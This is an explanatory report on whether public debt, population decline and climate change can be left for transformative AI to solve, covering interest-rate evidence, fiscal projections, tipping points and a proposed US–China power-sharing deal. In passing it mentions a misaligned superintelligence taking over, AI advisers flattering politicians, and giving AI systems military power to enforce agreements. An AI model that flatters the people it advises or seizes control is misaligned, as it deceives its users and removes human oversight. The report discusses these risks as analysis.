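Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the Ramsey rule to two extreme futures, one in which AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. With η set at 1 and δ at 1%, growth of 1% per person gives a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2%, which is fairly normal for a rich country, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

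Extinction risk raises interest rates through δ. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die soon, and when fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest. Chow and colleagues think share prices are a much worse guide than interest rates, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might raise or lower their value.

They test the growth half of the argument with inflation-linked bonds and professional long-run forecasts in up to 89 countries. A rise of one percentage point in expected growth was associated with real rates 0.2 to 1 point higher, averaging about 0.5. The relationship was positive in every comparison. But expected growth explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in real rates, and nothing in the data comes close to 30% growth.

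For the extinction half of their argument, Chow and colleagues rely on studies of how people respond to news about their own life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but neither directly tests how a whole market would respond to a threat to everyone.

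In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

### Where real rates stand in late 2026

Real interest rates are no longer low. On 23 November 2026, US inflation-protected government bonds had real yields of 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). An auction of ten-year inflation-protected bonds four days earlier produced the highest real yield since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The thirty-year real yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021 (Richter, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, 2026).

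Other causes, including the US central bank's fight against inflation, can explain much of the increase. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) points to government debt of $40 trillion, and to companies that issued nearly $1.7 trillion of bonds by August, 27% more than a year earlier. Some of those companies are borrowing to build AI data centres, and their borrowing can push up interest rates now even if AI later disappoints.

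Halperin said in March that yields were at their highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he takes this as evidence that markets aren't strongly confident that 30% growth is coming soon. He thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expect 5% growth.

Investors could also give explosive growth a large probability without yields coming close to 31%. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, weighted heavily toward those in which people still need the money. Suppose the normal real rate is 2%, and investors see a 50% chance that in 30 years they will be dead or so rich that the payout is worthless to them. They would pay half the normal price for a 30-year bond, which would raise its yield to only about 4.4%. A 95% chance would raise it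 to nearly 13%.

On the same assumptions, the actual yield of 3.19% corresponds to roughly a 30% chance of such a future. If the normal rate is 3%, the same yield corresponds to about a 5% chance. Nobody knows the normal rate precisely enough to choose between these estimates, so the calculation cannot produce a useful AI timeline. But if the theory is right, it suggests that investors as a whole are far from certain of either extinction or explosive growth within 30 years.

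### Might AI lower rates instead?

The theory itself is in dispute, partly because it matters how certain people are that they will get richer. If growth might be very high or very low, they have a reason to save in case it is low. With uncertain growth, the Ramsey rule gains a third term, becoming δ + ηg − ½η² × the variance of growth. In a model by Wachter and Wachter with expected long-term growth of about 7% a year and substantial risk, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

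Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. AI can shift wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares, so those who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer and keep saving. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that interest rates would rise substantially before AI arrived, assuming that a household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when AI was invented. Forecasts of interest rates therefore depend heavily on assumptions about ownership that nobody can yet check.

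Ordinary households may not be planning for AI at all. For *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) interviewed two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis who doubt that people connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. This objection is weaker than it looks because professional investors could still move bond prices if they expected the change.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). The researchers measured US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading AI companies released major models. On average, long-term yields fell by over 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. When the researchers split the dates by whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their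 date for general AI earlier or later, the falls were statistically significant only for the 17 dates around which the forecast moved earlier.

So good news about AI progress went with lower yields, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Investors might have begun to expect slower consumption growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. But those beliefs would have to change by a surprisingly large amount to explain the result, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other causes, including Maresca's. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so increase demand for safe bonds. The sample is small, and removing certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant. Still, planners have little reason to assume that a shorter AI timeline will be reflected in higher interest rates.

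### Counting AI's effects once

AI could void the pension reform, or it could leave the reform working but make pensioners so rich that they hardly notice the money. The second case is the growth effect in the Ramsey rule, which can reduce a project's value even if AI leaves the project intact.

The easiest way to avoid counting either effect twice is to calculate D(t) from the growth expected without AI and include all of AI's effects in k. Suppose AI would make pensioners ten times richer than they would otherwise be. With an η of 1, each dollar is worth a tenth as much to them, so k is 0.1 if the reform still works. If there is also a 50% chance that AI voids the reform, k is 0.05. At the constant rate with a 12-year median, the savings then keep about 22% of their value before ordinary discounting and 8% after.

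Using a market interest rate for D(t) can count the chance of AI twice. If investors shared this timeline and thought money would be worthless after AI, they would demand about 8% a year on a 30-year bond instead of a normal 2%. A planner who discounted at 8% would already have allowed for the 82% chance that AI arrives first, so multiplying by S(30) as well would leave 18% of 18%, or about 3%. The same mistake can occur if a government has included an allowance for catastrophes in δ and the planner counts an AI catastrophe again in k.

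The growth effect doesn't apply equally to every benefit. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but an extra year of life may matter just as much or more. Britain uses a lower discount rate for health because it expects the relative value of life to rise.

A project can also be worth more if it pays out mainly when people are poor. In Gollier's example, where the economy may grow or shrink, a guaranteed $1,000 in 100 years is worth $747 today. A project that pays $5,500 if the economy shrinks and $500 if it grows has the same average payout but is worth $4,068. One that pays $100 if the economy shrinks and $1,100 if it grows is worth only $83. If pension savings would matter most in a stagnant country that AI had never made rich, using their average benefit for b(t) would undervalue them. The planner should value the benefits in futures with and without AI separately before averaging.

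## Can public debt, population decline and climate change be left to AI?

Leaving a slow problem to AI means betting that AI will do a particular job by a particular date, and the job depends on the problem. AI could shrink a country's debt just by making its economy grow, but growth won't restore an ice sheet. Public debt is the easiest case to quantify, because governments publish long projections and several groups of economists added AI to them in 2026.

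### How US debt reaches 175% of GDP

The US government owes the public roughly as much as the country produces in a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's official forecaster, expects the debt to reach 175% of GDP, or $168 trillion, by 2056, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. That projection assumes Congress doesn't change current law, so temporary tax cuts expire on schedule. In *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, Auerbach and Gale (2026) assume Congress extends the cuts and maintains government services, and project 211%. They expect interest payments to exceed spending on either Social Security (the state pension) or Medicare (health insurance for the old) by 2047.

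A standard formula describes how the ratio of debt to GDP moves each year:

change in debt ratio ≈ primary deficit + debt ratio × (r − g) / (1 + g)

CBO projects that the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before it pays interest, will be 2.1% of GDP in 2036. If the debt equals a year's GDP, the economy's growth rate (g) has to exceed the average interest rate on the debt (r) by just over 2 percentage points to stop the ratio of debt to GDP from rising.

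AI could ease the burden of public debt. Higher incomes bring in more tax, which lowers the primary deficit, and a bigger economy makes existing debt smaller relative to GDP. But faster growth can also push up interest rates on government debt, and governments tend to spend extra revenue.

### Thiel, Musk and a billion robots

In June 2025 the investor Peter Thiel told Ross Douthat of the New York Times about a recent conversation with Elon Musk, who had been leading a drive to cut federal spending. Musk had predicted that the United States would have a billion humanoid robots within ten years. Thiel replied that "if that's true, you don't need to worry about the budget deficits", because growth would take care of them (quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution*). Musk kept worrying about the deficits, and Thiel suggested that he might not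 have thought it through, might not expect the robots to change the economy that much, or might see "big error bars" around the forecast.

If Musk was allowing for uncertainty, his position was consistent. Someone who thinks the robots have a 70% chance of arriving still sees a 30% chance of facing the debt without them. Musk later explained his position in terms of timing. In February 2026 he said the country was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, and that he had hoped his spending cuts would give them time to arrive, as Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*. By July he was telling The Economist that AI and robotics would make money irrelevant by 2036, according to Fortune (2026).

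Musk also expects prices to fall, which would make growth much less effective at reducing the debt burden. The government owes a fixed number of dollars. Suppose output grows by 10% a year while prices fall by 9%. GDP measured in dollars barely changes, so the debt stays about as large relative to GDP, and tax receipts don't grow either. The Federal Reserve could try to stop prices from falling by creating more money, but Musk doubts that the money supply could grow as fast as the robots' output.

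### What ordinary growth would do to the debt

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives the most detailed long-run estimates. It starts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s 30-year projection, which already allows for a small AI effect, and adds faster growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by 1.1% a year in most of the private sector.

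They work through four scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The last row of the table is a variant of the "capital wins" scenario. The debt figures are the CBO's 175% minus their estimated reductions.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
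| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |
| Capital wins, but wages share the gains | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 81% |

Debt still rises from today's 101% of GDP in all four main scenarios and falls only in the variant. Debt ends up lower when inequality rises than when growth is shared, because the richest fifth pay about 26% of their income in federal tax, compared with about 21% for the average household.

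Holding debt near today's level would take about 0.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth every year for 30 years. This estimate interpolates between the two scenarios that tax the extra income at the 26% rate. The technology boom of the late 1990s raised productivity growth by about 1 point from 1995 to 2005, according to Reason (2026). AI would have to nearly match that increase for three times as long.

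Even then, the improvement depends on Congress not spending the money. Of the 39-point reduction under shared growth, 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security benefits rise with prices after retirement, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. The projection also assumes that the budgets Congress sets each year, such as those for defence, education and research, will shrink from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5% by 2056. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has kept defence spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for three decades, and spending on most other programmes for six. They say the projected improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

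Some economists are more hopeful about revenue. In *The silent wager*, an analysis for the German development bank KfW, Bales (2026) argues that US tax receipts will grow faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. But the CBO estimates that, through this effect, an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth every year would raise revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after three decades.

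Public spending may also keep up with the economy even if nobody decides to expand the state. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models one reason, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose AI makes cars and software much cheaper, but a nurse can still care for only a few patients at a time. Hospitals have to pay nurses enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so nursing becomes more expensive compared with cars. If people won't accept much less nursing, it takes up a growing share of spending. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, makes a similar point about government wage bills. He expects AI to have only a tiny impact on US debt within a decade, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*.

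### Higher interest and lightly taxed capital

The government refinances its debt as old bonds mature, so a rise in interest rates gradually applies to all of it. Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. Without that rise, the debt under shared growth would be another 12 points lower after 30 years. They note that the true effect is uncertain, since foreign investment in an American AI boom might hold rates down, while spending on chips and power stations might push them up.

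The tax effect is larger. In "capital wins", AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth as in "rising inequality", yet the debt falls by exactly the same amount, because all the extra income goes to owners of capital and the government collects less of it. The researchers build up their tax rate in steps:

1. New investments that only just cover their costs face a tax rate of about 10%.
2. Income from existing assets and unusually high profits faces about 28%, because companies first pay 21% corporation tax and the owners then pay roughly 9% on what remains.
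3. Half the new income comes from each source, which gives an average of 19%.
4. Tax evasion brings the average down to 15%, against 26% for the same households' income in general.

Several of those numbers are rough guesses, particularly the half-and-half split, but the direction is hard to dispute under current law. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reaches a similar conclusion over a much shorter period. It estimates that federal revenue will be $216 billion higher in 2030 if GDP grows by 3.3% a year and labour's share of income falls. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* compares this with the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects for that year.

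Congress could change the tax rates. Dynan and colleagues discuss higher taxes on capital, taxes on consumption and a public fund that owns shares in companies. Whether AI fixes the budget may therefore depend more on Congress's ability to tax the owners of AI than on the technology itself.

### The next ten years

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, model a once-in-a-generation productivity boom up to 2036. If it resembled past booms, it could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. They then add five ways in which an AI boom might be different, and find that together these could take back more than half of the gain. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives some of the sizes:

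- Better medicine could leave 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, all of them drawing benefits.
- About 6 million fewer people might be working, so fewer would pay tax and more would need support.
- Interest on the debt could cost about $60 billion more.
- An arms race over AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.
- Income could move from wages to capital, which the government taxes at lower rates.

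Without these effects, the saving would be about $2.2 trillion in 2036. Bove estimates that including them reduces it to around $1 trillion or less. Reason's estimate for the same year is lower still, but covers only tax revenue. It finds that one extra percentage point of productivity growth would bring in $834 billion, about a fifth of the deficit Reason expects under current policies.

Yale's model covers nearly the same period but varies what happens to workers. Without an AI boom, it projects debt of 118% of GDP in 2035. If productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade, and everyone stays in work, debt stays at about 100%. If many displaced workers leave the labour force and receive $5,500 a year each, roughly the current level of unemployment benefits, debt reaches about 108%. If they receive $42,000 a year, the average value of retirement benefits,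 it reaches 112%, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. Losing the workers and paying them the lower benefit therefore adds about 8 points to debt, and the more generous support adds about 4 more.

The outlook is similar in other rich countries. Their debt is about 110% of output now. It is expected to reach roughly 150% in 2036, and an economist at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that an AI boom that raised employment would lower that figure by 10 percentage points, The Financial Express reports.

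These studies agree that AI would help but probably wouldn't be enough. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dynan and colleagues and Harris and colleagues both start from the CBO's projections. If the CBO is wrong about spending or interest rates, both studies will be wrong in the same direction.

### Growth far beyond the models

None of these studies describes an intelligence explosion. In "capital wins", Dynan and colleagues' fastest scenario, GDP is 35% higher after 30 years than it would have been without the extra AI effect. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. By then the economy is growing by 15% a year, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. Even that model leaves out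 the feedback loops that could make growth explosive.

Whether growth of 15% or 30% a year would wipe out the debt depends on the interest rate, as the formula shows. Under the Ramsey rule, growth of 30% can come with an interest rate of 31%. Once the government had refinanced its old bonds at that rate, its debt would grow slightly faster than the economy. Even with a balanced primary budget, a debt equal to GDP would rise by about 0.8 points a year. If growth instead rose to 11% while the safe rate fell to zero, close to the result of the model summarised by Marginal Revolution, the debt ratio would halve in under seven years with the primary budget still balanced.

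In the first case, the government would need a primary surplus of only about 1% of GDP to hold the debt ratio steady. A state that can tax an economy growing by 30% a year should manage that, but it may not be able to tax it. If nearly all income went to a few AI companies that could move their data centres abroad or block new taxes, public finances could deteriorate despite the boom. After an AI takeover, the debt ratio would no longer matter.

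Thiel's argument therefore works only if growth is far faster than the budget models assume and the government keeps the power to tax it. If both conditions hold, worrying about the 2056 deficit makes little sense.

### What it costs to wait

If AI falls short of expectations, the government will have to make the same adjustment later, with more debt. Suppose the interest rate settles one percentage point above the growth rate. Holding debt steady at 100% of GDP then takes a primary surplus of about 1% of GDP, while holding it at 175% takes about 1.7%. The difference of about 0.7% of GDP a year, or roughly $230 billion in today's economy, would be painful but affordable for a rich country.

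Waiting has other drawbacks. The Center for American Progress explains that when savers lend to the government, less money is left to invest in businesses, so productivity and wages grow more slowly. Investors could also suddenly lose confidence. Ma quotes the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, as warning that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" unless the government changes course. The United States has more protection than many other indebted governments because it borrows in its own currency, which other countries hold as a reserve.

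Dynan and colleagues think the best argument for waiting is that Congress could aim its policies at what AI actually does. But data arrive slowly, and legislators act even more slowly. Chinese exports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American factory jobs from 2000 to 2007, and much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched. In the "jobs lost, new jobs emerge" scenario, about 3 million people are affected at any one time. In the "capital wins" scenario, waiting for proof might also give the winners time to block reform.

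They suggest starting small now. The government could set up a limited scheme to top up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one, or begin buying shares for a public fund. It could also pass laws that take effect automatically if, for example, unemployment stays above a set level or capital's share of income passes a threshold. Congress would then not have to agree on when transformative AI will arrive.

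### Falling birth rates and the end of innovation

The usual worry about low birth rates is that too few workers will have to support too many pensioners, but the economist Robin Hanson has a more drastic one. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he now expects that as world population falls, the economy will shrink and bring innovation to a halt, starting in about 40 years and lasting several centuries. He thinks population will recover only because insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, keep growing, and he expects them to discard many modern values and inventions.

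If Hanson is right, people must invent AI before the pause begins for it to fix the problem. Otherwise, it may not come for centuries. He mentions, as "off chances", that human-level AI or much longer lifespans might arrive in time.

In standard growth theory, new ideas come from people looking for them, so innovation depends on population. Suppose each researcher has the same number of ideas every year, and the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year. Their future ideas will then total only about 100 years' worth at today's rate. If good ideas also get harder to find, the total is smaller still. With a growing population, the total has no limit.

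The same arithmetic suggests that Hanson's pause would come on slowly. A research workforce that shrank by 1% a year would still have about 60% of its original size after 50 years. The decline may also start later than he expects. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion, although a 2020 forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington put the peak in 2064. Countries could also turn a larger share of their people into researchers, since many talented children in poor countries never get the chance. For innovation to halt within about half a century, as Hanson expects, the economy would have to lose its ability to innovate much faster than it loses people. Supply chains and specialised industries might fail below a certain size, but population figures alone don't show that they would.

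The reply that appeals to AI is more direct, because AI could do the research itself. Fitting a smooth curve to Ord's forecast gives about a 23% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived 40 years from now. On those numbers, it would probably arrive in time, which Hanson treats as an off chance. Delaying AI development by five years for safety would raise the chance of missing the 40-year deadline only from about 23% to 26%.

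Transformative AI would also need robots in laboratories to replace missing scientists. Korinek and colleagues find that, even in their extreme scenario, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work that AI can't do. They think this is probably a lower bound, and their model stops decades before Hanson's deadline.

Hanson thinks that governments could reverse population decline by paying parents enough, and that they could borrow the money at no cost or risk. Presumably the extra children would repay the debt through their taxes as adults. But a child born in 2030 won't be a trained researcher until the mid-2050s, and if AI has replaced most workers by then, that child may never pay much income tax. The scheme would pay for itself mainly if transformative AI doesn't arrive, which is also when the extra people would be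 needed. That makes it reasonable insurance, provided the payments raise birth rates. Hanson doubts that elites would accept the consequences, such as earlier marriage and shorter schooling. His pessimism comes from his wider theory of how cultures drift into harmful norms.

A government that waits until 2045 to see whether AI arrives will have lost a generation of potential parents and the children they would have had. The human population could still recover over a century or two, so the loss is probably not permanent, but reversing it would be slow and very expensive.

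### Warming that growth can't pay off

Economic growth reduces the ratio of public debt to GDP even if the government never repays a dollar, but it doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, where each tonne goes on warming the planet for centuries. Because warming depends on total emissions to date, cutting emissions to zero would roughly stop temperatures from rising but would not bring them down.

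Lowering temperatures means taking carbon out of the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that reversing 0.1°C of warming would require a net removal of about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five to six years of current emissions. At $100 a tonne, far below the current cost of capturing carbon from the air with machines, this would cost $22 trillion, about a fifth of the world's yearly output. Today's world would struggle to pay that, but a world made ten times richer by AI could pay it easily. If AI also cut the price to $20 a tonne, avoiding a tonne of emissions now would mainly save the $20 needed to remove it later, plus the damage it does in the meantime. To that extent, carbon resembles a debt that AI could pay off.

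Climate change differs in having tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. In parts of the Amazon rainforest, for example, much of the rain is water released by trees upwind, so clearing or burning enough forest can dry out the rest. If a warmer, drier Amazon turns into grassland, removing carbon from the air decades later won't be enough to bring the forest back.

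David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), reviewed the evidence on when each threshold might come and how long the change would take. The table gives their central estimates, with ranges in brackets.

| Change | Warming that triggers it | Time to unfold |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs die off | 1.5°C (1 to 2) | About 10 years |
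| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5°C (2 to 6) | 100 years (50 to 200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation collapses | 4°C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years (15 to 300) |

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C and is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. At that pace, warming will pass 1.5°C around 2030 and 2°C around 2050. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his forecast leaves about a one in three chance that it comes after 2050. So the world may well cross the lowest thresholds before AI can help, but most of the damage would come long afterwards.

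Coral reefs are the clearest loss. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects them to decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. A superintelligence that arrived in 2045 might breed new corals, but few of the old reefs would be left to save.

AI has more time to help with the ice sheets because they respond slowly to warming. Temperatures may be able to exceed the threshold for some decades without committing the ice to collapse, provided they then fall again. AI that made carbon removal cheap by 2050 could therefore help prevent collapse, but by 2150 several metres of sea-level rise, spread over many centuries, might already be unavoidable.

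The Atlantic circulation carries warm water north and keeps Europe much milder than Canada at the same latitude. Estimates of when it might collapse vary widely. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) put the likely date around the middle of this century, with a range from 2025 to 2095, while the IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. An early collapse could coincide with the arrival of transformative AI. European governments would then face failing harvests and frozen energy systems while trying to negotiate over the technology.

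### AI as a source of emissions

AI also adds to the problem it might solve. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. AI accounts for only part of this use, but for much of its growth. By May 2026, the largest cloud companies were spending nearly a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

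The agency also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. It warned that such widespread use is not guaranteed, and that people might spend the savings on things that emit more. Both figures concern today's kind of AI. A breakthrough in fusion or batteries could cut emissions by much more.

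Transformative AI could also greatly increase emissions by speeding up economic growth. If the world economy grew by 15% a year, the rate that the US economy reaches in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 13% a year just to keep total emissions level. Emissions per dollar have been falling by around 2% a year. Robots could build solar farms very quickly, but richer people would fly more and eat more meat.

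A government that wants to cool the planet quickly might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the Earth by about half a degree for more than a year, so the basic method works, and it would be cheap. But it offsets warming without removing carbon. If a war or political collapse stopped the programme after 30 years, decades of offset warming could arrive within a few years. Planners who expect AI to make the coming decades turbulent have particular reason to be wary of a system that must run without interruption.

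### If the bet on AI fails

The three problems would also make each other worse if AI came late. A shrinking workforce lowers economic growth, which makes debt harder to carry, and an indebted government has less money for sea walls or payments to parents. A planner who relies on AI to solve all three is making one large bet, because a single disappointment would leave them all unsolved.

Debt is the safest of the three to leave for a while. Its cost grows gradually, a later government can reverse most of the damage, and rising interest rates will usually give some warning. Waiting on birth rates is riskier because any remedy takes about 25 years to produce a worker, so a government that acts in 2045 would gain few workers before 2070. Humanity would survive being wrong about either, though a country that suffered a debt crisis or lost half its people might not recover its former position.

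Humanity would probably also survive the climate tipping points, but some of the losses would be permanent on any timescale that matters to people. Money spent on avoiding those losses keeps more of its value after AI arrives than money spent on lowering the public debt expected in 2056. Planners should worry most about emissions that would push the climate past a tipping point before AI can help, and can be fairly relaxed about those that a richer world could later remove.

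## Which problems cannot be left for advanced AI to solve?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that many of the problems that matter most cannot be left for superintelligence to solve. Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment, making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, needs work before it arrives. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while people can ask an aligned one to solve everything else, so work done today on constitutions or tax systems achieves nothing.

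They reply first that they expect AI capable of replacing human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while elections, courts and human brains keep working at roughly their present pace. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Leaders in that position would have to rely mostly on the rules, treaties and advisers they already had.

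### Problems that arrive before the help

AI can solve a problem only if it becomes capable enough before the damage is done, and weaker AI may do the damage first. For example, AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods might come before AI that people trust to check them.

The most serious case is a human seizure of power. A president or company head might use AI that is far from superintelligent to watch opponents and replace disloyal staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already hold a lot of power than to take over by itself. Citizens couldn't then ask a superintelligence to restore democracy, because whoever had seized power would control the AI.

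Governments can sometimes postpone a problem until advanced AI can help them solve it. For instance, they could agree to temporarily ban sending probes to settle other star systems, which would leave time to work out, with AI advice, how to share out space.

### Options that expire

The best time to deal with a problem may be well before it arises. Countries are now setting the first norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has been in force for nearly 60 years. A new treaty that lasted half as long would still apply in the 2050s, when companies might be mining asteroids.

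Some procedures take a fixed amount of time however clever the participants are. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One likely reason is that the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but legislatures would still have to ratify it. Leaders also need time to learn. A leader who first hears of digital minds during an intelligence explosion may have to decide within weeks whether those minds should have rights.

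Terms of office cause another delay. On Kokotajlo's forecast, as reported by Ord, the US president elected in 2028 is the most likely to be in office when expert-level AI arrives. If voters choose badly, they may be unable to correct the mistake before the most important decisions.

### The 20% bargain

The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both should want such a deal, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

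A guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of winning everything give the same amount on average, but the guarantee is worth more if each extra slice matters less to someone who already has a lot. For example, if a share's value is its square root, the guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. The rival, which has the other 80% chance of winning, also gains from a deal, though less. A guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 to it, compared with 0.8 for the gamble.

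With these values, a country whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed share above p². The table shows how the range of acceptable deals shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A leader will promise to give up 20% only while its chance of winning is below about 89%. Once it has won, it is choosing between keeping 80% and keeping 100%, and it no longer has a self-interested reason to share.

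A ruler who cares only about dominating the rival would refuse the deal at any odds, but one who values each additional share equally might accept if racing is dangerous. Suppose racing has a 10% chance of destroying everything and a deal would remove that danger. The expected shares from racing then fall from 80% and 20% to 72% and 18%, leaving 10% for the two sides to divide through a deal.

Enforcement is the harder problem, because the winner would be strong enough to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and hope that AI could help. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody their compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it, but nobody yet knows how to build a system that both sides could safely trust with that power.

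The bargain is easier to imagine within a country that still has working courts and elections. Almost all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, and most of them don't expect to belong to such a group. As it becomes clearer who might gain such power, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

### Who gets AI advice, and what it is like

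Early work can also change how much help people get from superintelligence. If researchers collect good data on a problem and define it clearly beforehand, AI may be able to solve it some months sooner, which could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Officials may also distrust the best models, or be unable to use them because of procurement or secrecy rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

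It also matters whether AI advisers flatter politicians or raise objections, and whether they refuse to help with schemes for personal gain. AI companies write documents that specify how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that norms set in these documents now could carry over to superintelligent advisers. If only a few executives had access to such advisers, everyone else would find it harder to hold those executives to account.

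### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some work to AI. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, researchers who search for drug candidates by hand will help only the patients who need those drugs before the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late in an intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in these subjects, which might affect more urgent problems.

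Their reply to the dilemma gives three conditions for leaving a problem to AI:

- AI that can solve the problem will arrive before the problem does serious, lasting damage.
- The options for solving it will still be open.
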